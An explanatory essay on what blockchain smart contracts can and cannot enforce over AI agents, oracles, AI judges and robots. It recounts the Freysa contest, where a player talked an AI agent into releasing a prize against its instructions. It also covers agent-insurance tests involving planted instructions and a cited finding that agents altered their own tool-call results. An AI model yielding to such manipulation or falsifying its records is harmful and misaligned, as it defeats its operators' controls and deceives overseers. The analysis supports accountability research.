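Allen and colleagues list "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among the common misconceptions about blockchains. They give several reasons why recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain does not make the model trustworthy, although some companies suggest it does. A record of the training data does not prove that the developer used those data and no others. The same data can produce models that behave differently, depending on the training procedure and the computers involved. Because training involves randomness, outsiders usually cannot repeat it and get the same parameters. Even someone who has the parameters has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

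A public hash of the company's reviewing model, together with valid evidence for each answer, still links the answer to the model that the auditors tested. How much assurance this gives depends on how good their tests were.

### Votes about training

Some people want a community, not only a company, to decide how an AI model behaves. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, members of the public suggested principles for a model and voted on them. Allen and colleagues report that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. But the participants had to rely on the developers to train the model on the principles they had chosen.

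A contract could hold a deposit that the developers lose unless they prove that the training followed the vote. Allen and colleagues consider this a possible substitute for the broken link between on-chain votes and off-chain models, but proofs of training remain far from practical for the most advanced models. Without them, the survey concludes, decisions made by on-chain vote "lack teeth".

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of proving training with the example of Kaizen, an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and each step of a large language model involves far more computation.

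Liang and colleagues therefore prove how the finished model performs. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text or how often it refuses dangerous requests, and sets an acceptable range. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model's parameters, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer then runs the committed model on the texts and proves its score, and the auditor accepts if the score is within the range. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations, which the researchers measured separately, not a complete proof.

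A contract could release a grant only to a developer who proves an acceptable score. This would reward the result the community wanted, but the developer could still have trained on data that the vote had ruled out. The score also covers only the auditor's texts, and the developer could pass the test with one model and offer customers another.

### Words that never reach the contract

The company's contract can ignore every answer that lacks valid evidence. If the operator replaces the reviewing model with a cheaper one, the 300 dollars stay in the account. But the cheaper model can still email the supplier that the payment is on its way, or advise an employee in a chat to pay by bank transfer. These messages never pass through the contract. The supplier or the employee could insist on a proof and check it on their own computer, but the contract would play no part in that check.

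Even when the money passes through the contract, a model's decision can release it for a bad reason. In a November 2024 contest, players paid to send messages to Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a prize, and tried to persuade it to hand over the money. It had been instructed never to do so, whatever anybody wrote. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won $47,316.05. The Decoder gives the prize as 13.19 ETH and reports that the code of the contract and the website was public.

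The fees also followed a fixed rule. The first message cost 10 dollars, and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more, up to a maximum of 4,500 dollars. Of each fee, 70 per cent went into the prize pool and the rest to the developer. By this rule, message number 482 cost

10 × 1.0078^481 ≈ 420 dollars.

The Decoder reports an average price of 418.93 dollars, but this is probably the price of one of the last messages. An average that high would have added about 141,000 dollars to the pool, three times the actual prize.

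The winner used only text and did not break the contract or steal a key. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code, the language model called a function to decide whether to pay. Once a player persuaded the model to call it, the prize went out as the rules provided. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) treats the payment as harm to property, although the players had paid for a chance to cause it.

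Trusted hardware, a dispute procedure or a zero-knowledge proof would not have protected the prize, because each would only have confirmed that this model had called the payment function after receiving this message. A numerical limit on payments would have helped more. At the exchange rate implied by the prize, a cap of 1 ETH a day would have kept the first day's loss to about 3,600 dollars. The instruction never to pay is a safety property, which a contract can enforce without any AI model. If the contract had contained no way to pay out the prize, no message could have released it, but nobody would have had a reason to play.

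## Deposits, outside reports and penalties

The company's 1,000-dollar deposit backs its promise that its agent will not pass customers' data to outsiders. No contract can enforce that promise directly. If somebody establishes that there was a leak, the contract takes the deposit (blockchain developers call this slashing) and pays it to the customer. Otherwise the company eventually gets the money back. A contract can make either payment reliably, but it is harder to get a reliable report and verdict first.

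### A deposit system for AI agents

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built such a system and ran it on the Base blockchain (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). In their example, the provider of an email assistant promises that the assistant will write only to addresses on a list.

1. The provider deposits 1 ETH and sets a payout of 0.1 ETH. The contract stores the payout and hashes of the rule and the address list, so the provider cannot quietly change them.
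2. While the assistant works, the software around the model records each use of a tool. After every record, it signs a hash of the whole record so far and sends it to the user. It also puts some of these hashes on the chain.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and adds a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to a verifier, an independent party that both sides trust. The verifier compares the record with the hashes, applies the rule and submits a verdict.
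5. If there was a breach, the contract pays the user 0.1 ETH and returns the bond. If not, the provider receives the bond.

The user also wins if the provider sends no record or one that does not match the hashes. The provider holds the evidence against itself, so without this rule it would gain by withholding or altering it. Each session costs less than a cent in blockchain fees.

Hua and colleagues applied such rules to recorded test runs of AI agents. The rules detected at least one breach in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6 per cent, and raised a false alarm in 20 of 298 clean runs, or 6.7 per cent. Detection varied widely between sets of tests. In one set, attackers planted instructions for the agent, and the researchers could write rules against known attacks, such as a ban on sending a particular phishing link. The rules caught more than 90 per cent of the runs with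 breaches in that set. In another, agents served simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy, and the rules caught only 49 of 274 runs with breaches, or 18 per cent.

Many breaches in the customer-service tests depended on whether the customer had agreed to something, and customers agreed in ordinary conversation, which the rules could not parse. When the researchers gave the agents a tool that asked for permission in a fixed format, detection rose to 60 per cent. The same weakness caused false alarms. When one user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address, the rule flagged a breach because the address was not on the list.

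The payout in this system is a fixed sum, whatever the damage. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, instead try to compensate for the actual loss. Suppose an agent deletes too many rows from a database. The operator restores what it can from a backup, and signed receipts record how many rows remain lost and how long the database was down. The contract then computes the compensation from these numbers, up to a cap. In tests, this cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permissions and local repairs alone. An escrow service run by a single company covered losses equally well, so the blockchain's only advantage was that no single party could withhold the payment.

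Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and physical effects from their system, because nobody can undo such harm or credibly measure it in advance. The system therefore does not cover the company's promise about customer data. A contract can still impose a fixed penalty for a leak, but 1,000 dollars may bear little relation to the customer's loss.

### Reports from outside the chain

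Suppose the agent's own record shows no leak, but a journalist reports finding the customers' data for sale on a website. An oracle can confirm the source of the report but not its truth. Confirming the source is sometimes enough, as in Caldarelli's example of a university that signs its degree certificates. The signature is enough proof for most purposes because the university decides who has a degree. No institution has the same authority over whether an agent leaked a file.

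Asking several reporters protects against a single liar. But reporters can collude, and if they are anonymous, one person can pose as several. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that 41 oracle manipulations of various kinds cost users of blockchain finance more than 400 million dollars in 2022.

The best evidence on how oracles handle difficult questions comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires. It uses an oracle called UMA, which accepts a proposed answer unless somebody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. The proposer and the challenger both put up bonds. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, with one vote per token. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed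 answers, or about 1 per cent.

A low rate of disputes can mean that the answers are right or that nobody checked them. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose system uses the same oracle, calculate when checking pays. Let *b* be the proposer's bond, γ*b* the challenger's bond, *c* the cost of investigating, and *q* the chance that the challenge succeeds. The challenger gains *b* after a success and loses γ*b* after a failure, so a challenge is worthwhile only if

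*qb* − (1 − *q*)γ*b* − *c* > 0, or *q* > (γ + *c*/*b*) / (1 + γ).

If both sides post bonds of 100 dollars and an investigation costs 20 dollars, a challenger must be at least 60 per cent confident of winning to expect to break even. With bonds of 10 dollars, the required confidence would be 150 per cent, so nobody who cares only about money would investigate. False reports about small sums can therefore go unchallenged.

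### A market that paid out for a deal nobody had signed

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about 7 million dollars on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's estimate for "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, and that the bet was settled as "yes" without any official agreement. Polymarket acknowledged that the settlement was premature but defended the voting process. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, a single actor had used 25 per cent of the voting power. The contracts worked correctly, in that they received the answer "yes" and paid those who had bet on it.

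Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, suggests that this case was not isolated. Over a year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome of more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost their bets. One voter who bet on the disputes he helped to decide argued that judges without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

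UMA also penalises voters in the minority. The penalty is meant to reward accuracy, but to avoid it, voters have to predict how others will vote. The truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that voters may abandon the truth when a large token holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, and that the system can fail when an attacker stands to gain more from a false verdict than the system's economic security. A deposit against misconduct by an AI agent creates the same temptation, because a claimant can take the deposit if voters wrongly find misconduct.

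Honest voters also disagree about what words mean. Traders exchanged more than 200 million dollars in a market on whether Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders could not agree on whether this was a suit (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). Dates can be ambiguous too. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May 2026 but did not disclose the sale until 1 June, and traders in a market worth over 60 million dollars disputed whether it had sold "by May 31".

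Polymarket prevents some disputes by clarifying its rules later. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of them issued after the request to the oracle had been made. A company that locks up a deposit would be unwise to let someone else reinterpret its promise this way, but if nobody has that power, the parties are bound by the original wording.

### "Respect privacy" as a contract condition

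Suppose the company wants to promise more than an approved list of recipients, so it offers a deposit that it will lose if its agent fails to respect privacy. A programmer could try several ways of defining a breach.

| Condition for a breach | A violation it misses | A harmless act it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is not on an approved list | The agent sends a full medical file to an approved courier who needs only an address | A customer asks the agent to send her own file to her new doctor |
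| The message contains a customer's name or account number | The agent writes that the mayor's wife has cancelled her fertility treatment | The agent greets a customer by name |
| The person has not signed a consent form | The customer signed a 40-page form without reading it | The agent tells an ambulance crew about an unconscious customer's allergies |

The programmer can add exceptions for doctors, greetings and emergencies, but each exception contains another word that needs interpreting. What counts as an emergency? Privacy depends on who learns what about whom, for what purpose, and what the person could reasonably expect. No list of addresses and text patterns captures this, so the contract has to accept somebody's verdict:

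```
claim(message_hash, verdict, signature):
    require signature is valid for JUDGE
    require verdict == "breach"
    require paid[message_hash] == false
    paid[message_hash] = true
    pay(customer, 1000)
```

The code checks that the right judge signed, that the verdict is "breach", and that nobody has already collected money for the same message. It does not enforce privacy itself, because the judge decides whether the agent violated it. The code doesn't contain the word "privacy" and would work the same way if the judge were deciding on another question, such as whether the agent had been polite.

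Broader values raise the same problem. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits "arbitrary interference" with privacy, and somebody has to decide which interference is arbitrary. Many of the United Nations' development goals do have numerical indicators, such as the share of people below the international poverty line. An oracle could report that figure, but nobody could tell from it what one AI agent had contributed. A contract that slashed the agent's deposit whenever poverty rose would penalise the agent even when a drought or war was the cause.

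### Whether contracts need human-like judgement

In 2016, after a thief exploited the code of an investment fund on Ethereum, programmers discussed whether smart contracts are "AI-complete", meaning that they could replace ordinary contracts only with the help of AI that has human-like judgement. Wei Dai, who had proposed a digital currency called b-money in 1998, argued that without such an AI on the blockchain, smart contracts suit only uses that need no judgement, which are apparently few. One example was a commission for an informative and attractive website, because defining these adjectives mathematically would cost far more than building the site.

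Other participants replied that a contract can collect signed opinions from people in about a dozen lines of code. Dai's own design for b-money had included a human arbitrator, who would pay a deposit into escrow along with the other parties. Nobody would get any money back until everyone agreed, which would give the arbitrator a reason to be fair but would also let a stubborn party keep everyone else's money locked up.

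Language models have since weakened Dai's objection, because they can assess reasonably well whether a website is informative. But they only make such judgements easier to obtain, and the contract still depends on the judge being trustworthy.

Levy (2017) argues in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* that even perfect enforcement would miss much of what people use contracts for. Companies often leave terms vague on purpose. In a 1963 study, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that businessmen avoided planning for every contingency because haggling over remote possibilities could lose them a sale and spoil a good relationship. People also include terms that no court would enforce, such as a penalty for infidelity in a marriage contract, to tell each other what they expect. And they often leave valid terms unenforced because they want to keep a customer or prefer to negotiate.

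Levy sees advantages in automation for people who cannot afford a lawsuit, but it can also take away the protection that slow enforcement gives poorer people. Some car lenders, for example, have installed devices that disable the vehicle as soon as the borrower misses a payment.

This argument applies more to some deposits than others. A limit on daily transfers loses little by being rigid, but a promise to respect privacy is deliberately vague, and a company that replaces it with an approved list is making its customers a different promise. The freedom not to enforce a term is easier to preserve. In the system of Hua and colleagues, nothing happens until a user files a challenge, so a customer who accepts an apology can choose not to file one.

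### AI as the judge

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose AI judges as part of a larger plan. They expect that artificial general intelligence (AI able to perform all the tasks that humans can) might first emerge from many specialised agents trading with one another, and they want this trade to take place in a controlled market. A smart contract for each task would set the payment terms, limit computing power and data, and require the agent to follow certain constitutional principles (written standards of conduct). An AI judge would read the result and return "pass" or "fail". A "fail" would block the payment and alert human or automated overseers.

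Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would also have to deposit a stake. If an independent AI judge found that it had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would pay the stake to the victim or to an insurance pool. The code can only store the text of the principles and act on the judge's answer, although Tomašev and colleagues speak of encoding the principles in the contract. The proposal therefore depends on the judge, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. AI judges need protection from manipulation, should come from independent bodies, and must pass strict assessments. The plan also includes many other safeguards, such as isolation from the internet and reliable ways to shut agents down.

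Wen and colleagues asked five language models with internet access to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information available before UMA's final vote. The best model agreed with UMA's verdict in 232 cases, or 89.58 per cent. This is a rough guide to the model's accuracy, because a model that matched every UMA verdict, including any mistaken ones, would have scored 100 per cent.

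Kota tested panels of three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a betting site whose staff settle the outcomes. The best single model was right 82.42 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this only to 83.43 per cent. If three models were each right 82 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, a majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But the models tended to get the same questions wrong, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76 per cent, because models that had been right switched to the answers of confident models that were wrong.

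The panel is better used to decide only the easy cases. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 97.87 per cent of those. Kota would send the rest to people. The panel used small or older models, so current models would probably do better. But a panel's ruling on privacy may never be confirmed as right or wrong, unlike its answer to a betting question, which has a definite result that becomes public.

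### A million outputs

A judge that is right 99 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the breaches it reports. Suppose an agent produces a million outputs, of which 0.1 per cent violate privacy. The judge misses 5 per cent of the violations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless outputs.

| Outputs | Judge reports a breach | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 violations | 950 | 50 |
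| 999,000 harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 reported breaches (8.7 per cent) are real. The company would lose 950,000 dollars for violations and 9.99 million dollars for harmless outputs if each report cost it 1,000 dollars. With the error rates Hua and colleagues measured, the judge would catch about 636 violations and raise about 67,000 false alarms.

A stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but misses more violations. Ray shows that this trade-off is unavoidable once a judge makes the best possible use of its information, and that combining several judges with the same information does not remove it. A second judge with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still confirm about 900 violations, but only if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Kota's results suggest that two language models would often make the same mistake.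 People could review the reports instead. At ten minutes each, 10,940 reports would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The company can avoid most false alarms by judging only outputs that someone complains about. If half of 1,000 complaints are justified, the same judge confirms 475 violations and wrongly upholds only 5 complaints. However, customers cannot complain about leaks they never discover.

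### When a deposit deters

Let *G* be what the agent's owner gains from a breach, *D* the deposit, and *p* the chance of losing it after a breach. An owner who cares only about money compares the gain *G* with the expected loss *pD*. The breach pays if *G* − *pD* > 0, so the deposit deters only if

*pD* > *G*.

If an owner has a 0.2 chance of losing a 10,000-dollar deposit, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars. The deposit therefore does not deter an owner who can sell a customer list for 3,000 dollars. The owner expects to make 1,000 dollars whether customers lose 5,000 dollars or 5 million, because the formula does not include harm to customers.

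Even with a good judge, *p* can easily be as low as 0.2, because a customer must notice the leak and file a claim, and the judge must then confirm it. If customers notice 30 per cent of leaks and file claims for 80 per cent of those, and the judge confirms 85 per cent of the claims, *p* is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.2. An agent may also act to lower *p*. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed.

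A fast agent can earn more than the deposit before the first verdict arrives. If it sells 100 records at 500 dollars each in that time, the owner gains 50,000 dollars and can lose only the 10,000-dollar deposit, so the sales are profitable even if detection is certain. Recourse addresses this for the actions it covers by allowing a new action only if the deposit can pay for it and all open claims. This does not work for unseen actions such as emails.

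### Innocent owners and new identities

Honest owners can lose deposits too. If *f* is the chance of losing the deposit without a breach, honesty costs *fD* on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes

(*p* − *f*)*D* > *G*.

If the judge slashes honest and dishonest owners equally often, no deposit deters dishonesty, however large. An honest owner's risk of a wrongful penalty also grows with the number of outputs the judge examines. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, an honest agent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful penalty in 100 outputs. An appeals period before the payout would help, since nobody can take the money back from the recipient afterwards.

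Some owners would lose the deposit because a user provoked the breach. Hua and colleagues let users collect the payout even after tricking the agent with hidden instructions, because they hold that an agent should follow its rules whatever it reads. This rule gives providers a reason to build robust agents, but it also pays people to attack them.

A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise can also abuse the system by doing so in its own sessions and collecting the payouts, leaving nothing in the reserve for real customers. Hua and colleagues expect damage to the provider's reputation to discourage this, since everyone can see on the chain that the reserve is empty. But this discourages a provider less if it can return under a new name.

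*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose long, good record attracts business, which gives it a reason to stay honest but also increases how much it can steal at once. After a fraud, the agent starts again with a poor reputation or a new identity. In a simplified version, let *V* be the future business that the owner loses if caught, and *K* the cost of starting again. Fraud is deterred if *p*(*D* + *V* + *K*) > *G*. With *p* = 0.2, a deposit of 10,000 dollars and future business worth 20,000, the owner expects to lose at least 6,000 dollars, which is enough to deter a gain of 5,000. If a new identity is free and quickly attracts the same customers, the expected loss falls to the 2,000 dollars from the deposit.

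The deposit itself stays in the contract when the owner abandons the old name, but it must stay there long enough for customers to discover a leak. If the owner can withdraw it after 30 days and customers typically discover leaks after 90, the chance of losing it is close to zero. Tomašev and colleagues would also require each agent's cryptographic identity to be linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. This would make it harder to start again under a new name, but the contract would have to rely on whoever checked the documents.

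### Who feels the loss

These conditions describe an owner who weighs gains against losses, but the agent chooses the action and the owner loses the money. The owner can tell the agent about the deposit, and a model that follows instructions well may then become more cautious, unless it is following an attacker's instructions. Hua and colleagues measured how often their system detects breaches, but not whether the threat of a penalty prevents them.

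*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making an agent's sponsor liable at first and gradually moving towards insurance and stakes that agents post themselves. A stake would deter an agent only if the agent had learned to value keeping the money. An agent that valued money highly might also be more willing to break rules for profit. Insurance would pay victims more reliably, but it would weaken the owner's motive to prevent harm unless careless owners paid higher premiums.

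Defenders of deposits can reply that a large enough deposit at least gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent. Suppose supervision reduces the chance of a leak from 10 to 2 per cent a year. With a 10,000-dollar deposit and a 0.2 chance of losing it after a leak, supervision saves the owner

(0.10 − 0.02) × 0.2 × 10,000 = 160 dollars a year.

The reply is therefore right in principle, but this deposit would justify paying for only a few hours of supervision. A deposit of 250,000 dollars would justify spending up to 4,000 dollars a year. But if each leak costs customers 500,000 dollars, the same supervision prevents 40,000 dollars of expected harm a year. The owner would save that much only if the deposit were 2.5 million dollars.

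Few companies could lock up such a sum for one agent. Doing so would cost 125,000 dollars a year at a 5 per cent cost of capital, more than three times the harm that the supervision prevents. Gatta and colleagues warn that larger deposits also make honest work more expensive. Wrongful penalties grow in proportion to the deposit, and so does the reward for bribing a judge or tricking the agent. Some harms, such as a large epidemic, would exceed any deposit a company could afford.

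Raising the chance of detection is often cheaper than requiring a larger deposit. If better records increased that chance from 0.2 to 0.8, the 10,000-dollar deposit would deter gains of up to 8,000 dollars instead of 2,000, without locking up more money. The permission tool that Hua and colleagues added to their customer-service tests is one such improvement. But a higher penalty also gives the owner a stronger reason to avoid being caught. The rule that a missing record counts against the provider removes one way of avoiding detection, but it does not help if the agent passes the task to a second agent whose actions nobody records.

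## Machines and events in the physical world

A smart contract can bind a machine only if a sensor reports physical events to the ledger and an actuator, a part that moves or switches something, acts on what the ledger records. The contract supplies neither device, so its control over the machine depends on the people who build and maintain that equipment.

### A door lock and a rental car

Suppose a holiday flat has a connected lock, and a contract admits a guest until noon on Sunday.

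1. The guest pays, and the contract records the guest's address and the expiry time.
2. At the door, the lock sends a random number to the guest's phone, which signs it with the guest's private key.
3. The lock's controller verifies the signature and queries a blockchain node to find out whether the contract lists this address.
4. If it does, the controller switches on a motor that draws back the bolt.
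5. A sensor on the door can then report to the contract that the door has opened.

The contract fully controls only the record in step 1. If the guest has not paid, the contract withholds that record, and a lock that works as designed stays shut. But the lock's maker wrote the software that reads the record and can usually change that software with an update. A small lock has no room for a copy of the blockchain, so step 3 relies on someone else's node, and a false "yes" from that node opens the door. When the battery runs out, the lock's design determines whether the bolt stays shut or springs open. Someone with a crowbar can force the door open, whatever the chain records. The contract also cannot make the guest leave on Sunday, since the lock only controls entry.

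A smart contract can withhold permission to start a rental car's engine, but it cannot bring the car back. This kind of control works best when the event that triggers it takes place on the ledger. Levy gives the example of lenders who disable a car after a missed payment, which Gans (2019) also mentions in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*. If the borrower pays in tokens, the contract can detect a missed payment without a sensor, and only the ignition has to respond to the contract. A contract that forbids driving on unpaved roads also needs a reliable report of where the car has been.

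### What a chain can certify about a self-driving car

Allen and colleagues use a self-driving car to separate the parts of an automated decision. The owner's intent is for the car to stop at stop signs. The input is a stream of data from cameras and other sensors. A program looks for a stop sign in this input, and its output is a STOP code if it finds one. This code is only a signal to an actuator, so the brakes still have to act on it.

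| Part | What a contract could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The owner signed a written rule | Whether the rule covers a sign held up by a road worker |
| Input | A known camera signed the pictures | Whether mud or a sticker hid the sign |
| Program | The car ran the approved version | Whether that version recognises every stop sign |
| Output | The program issued a STOP code for this input | Whether the brakes worked |

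Signatures, trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs would provide the evidence for these checks. This evidence could be valuable after an accident, though it would not help the car stop in time. If the car had failed to stop, investigators could establish that the maker had not secretly swapped the program and that the program had issued a STOP code, and then examine the brakes.

### Authorising a trip but not a braking decision

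A contract's records change only when the network adds a block. In 2022, Ethereum set the interval between blocks at 12 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) travels 360 metres in that time. If its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it can stop in about 4.3 seconds and 64 metres. A car that waited for a contract to approve its braking could hit an obstacle at full speed. Even with a new block every second, it could travel another 30 metres before it began to brake.

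The car can look up an existing record faster, because it can carry a copy. But the copy cannot contain a decision about a child who has just run into the road. A contract is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether the car may start a trip, who may use it and in which city.

Even permission for a trip needs careful design if the owner can revoke it on the way. Cutting the engine in the fast lane could cause an accident, so a sensible designer would let the car pull over first. The designer also has to decide what the car does when it loses its connection, for example in a tunnel. If the car stops whenever it cannot confirm its permission, a network failure will strand it, but if it carries on, anyone who blocks the signal can evade a revocation.

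### Paying a robot for its work

Paying for finished work avoids the timing problem, because the contract acts only after the machine has moved. *RODEO* (Groshev and Castelló Ferrer, 2026) tested this with a robot that collected rubbish in a university laboratory. For each item, the organisation running the laboratory put 100 tokens into escrow. The robot picked up the item, dropped it into a bin with a camera, and submitted a log of its movements and sensor readings. A program on a local server replayed the log in a simulator at three times normal speed. It checked the robot's route, arm movements and gripper release, as well as the bin's confirmation, then reported a verdict to the contract.

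Over three days the robot completed 51 collections and bought 8 battery charges at 200 tokens each. A typical collection took 3.2 minutes, and the verdict took another 1.1 minutes. The contract controlled only the tokens. If the robot had knocked over a chair on its way to the bin, the contract would still have paid, because the checker did not test for damage.

Groshev and Castelló Ferrer acknowledge that fake sensor messages or a copy of an old log could fool the checker, and they suggest having secure hardware sign the logs. A signature would expose later changes to a log, but the robot could still earn 100 tokens for a bottle that somebody had dropped on purpose. Checking was also unusually easy in the laboratory, because a motion-capture system tracked the position of objects and the bin provided a second source of evidence. A robot that cleans streets would usually have neither source.

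### Robot swarms with a token economy

Several robots can check one another's reports. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried this in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, with up to 24 small wheeled robots and with up to 120 in simulation. The robots had to estimate what share of a black-and-white tiled floor was white (the correct answer was 25 per cent). Each robot wandered at random, sampled the floor once a second, and exchanged data with any robot within 10 centimetres. Together they ran a private blockchain with at least 15 seconds between blocks.

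A contract on this blockchain managed the shared estimate through a small economy:

- A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
- Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those too far from the current shared estimate and averages the rest.
- Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 tokens back and divide the payments of the rejected robots equally. If the contract accepts 13 estimates out of 16, each of the 13 robots gains 3 × 40 / 13, or about 9.2 tokens.
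- Every robot can also claim 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This lets all of them take part at first, but later they depend on rewards.

The faulty robots always reported 0 per cent white. With 9 faulty robots out of 24, a plain average would be 15 × 25 / 24, or about 15.6 per cent, 9.4 percentage points below the true value of 25 per cent. With the contract, the median error stayed below 2.2 points in simulation and in five runs with real robots. In the larger simulated swarms, where a quarter of the robots were faulty, it stayed below 3 points.

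The two papers disagree on how far an estimate may deviate before the contract discards it. Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives it as 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. After a first round with 9 faulty robots, the shared estimate would be about 15.6 per cent. A limit of 20 points would admit reports of 0 per cent, whereas a limit of 10 would exclude them and keep a correct report of 25 per cent.

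The contract limited a robot's influence on the shared estimate but did not control its movement. A faulty robot that ran out of tokens could no longer submit estimates, but it could keep driving around the arena, because each robot's own software steered it and avoided obstacles. Strobel and colleagues note that this is why the delays between blocks did no harm. They suggest that contracts could process safety-critical data while the robots handle time-critical data themselves.

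### Cleverer faults and physical attacks

A robot that knows the contract's limit can stay just inside it. Zakir and colleagues tested robots that always reported about 9 points below the shared estimate. If a share *s* of the robots does this, and every robot reports once per round, the estimate settles at

25 − 9*s* / (1 − *s*) per cent.

The estimate is 20.5 per cent when a third of the robots are faulty and 16 per cent when half are. If slightly more than half are faulty, the estimate falls below 15 per cent and the contract begins to reject correct reports.

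Faulty robots can also earn influence before they misuse it. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots jointly trained an AI model and earned tokens for useful contributions. Some faulty robots sent good contributions at first to collect tokens they could later use to manipulate the model. These robots earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when the swarm had three or more of them.

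Zakir and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot lists suspects by a method it need not reveal. The contract expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. In the hardest test, the experimenters added only faulty robots to a swarm of 12 honest ones. When newcomers could vote after submitting one valid estimate, the faulty share of the swarm rose as high as 100 per cent. When they first had to submit ten, it still rose as high as 80 per cent, but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the experimenters had stopped adding faulty robots. The votes also expelled some honest robots. The other robots ignore an expelled robot, but physically removing it is a separate task.

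In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when robots misbehave physically as well as in voting. Twelve robots, up to four of them attackers, had to report the colour of a marked object. They backed their reports with tokens, and the contract decided on a proposal once it had received more than two thirds of the tokens that the swarm could deposit on it. A higher threshold would let attackers with slightly less than a third of the tokens block every decision by withholding them, while a lower one would let them supply more than half of the deposits on a proposal and win the vote.

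The contract accepted no false colour in 160 runs with real robots and attackers. In 400 longer simulations, each with four attackers, the system failed 5 times, and the attackers ended up with more than 60 per cent of the tokens. In some of the real runs, the attackers parked side by side in front of the object so that other robots could not reach it. This delayed agreement about as much as the most disruptive attack that used false and missing reports, but in the simulations the attackers lost their tokens more slowly. Pacheco and colleagues call protection against physical interference an open problem. They suggest that the robots could report such attacks and agree on who was responsible. However, the robots would first have to see the attack, and the contract could only punish the attackers afterwards.

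### What the parties know and the contract does not

Gans argues that code can capture every clause of an agreement but cannot determine whether the event that triggers a clause has happened. A buyer may see immediately that a machine part is defective and still be unable to prove it to anyone else. Gans therefore distinguishes the cost *m* of checking whether the other party has kept its promise from the cost *z* of proving it to an outsider. Let *d* be the amount that the loser of a dispute pays the winner. In Gans's model, an agreement is feasible only if *d* > *z* and

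joint benefits > joint costs × (1 + *m* / (*d* − *z*)).

If *d* is 50 dollars, *z* is 40 and *m* is 10, the benefits must be more than twice the costs. A blockchain that reduces *m* to 1 dollar lowers that threshold to 1.1 times the costs. But if proof costs more than 50 dollars, the agreement fails however cheap checking becomes. Gans finds nothing in blockchain technology itself that makes proof cheaper. Sensors can measure the quality of some goods, but Gans does not expect them to be a general solution.

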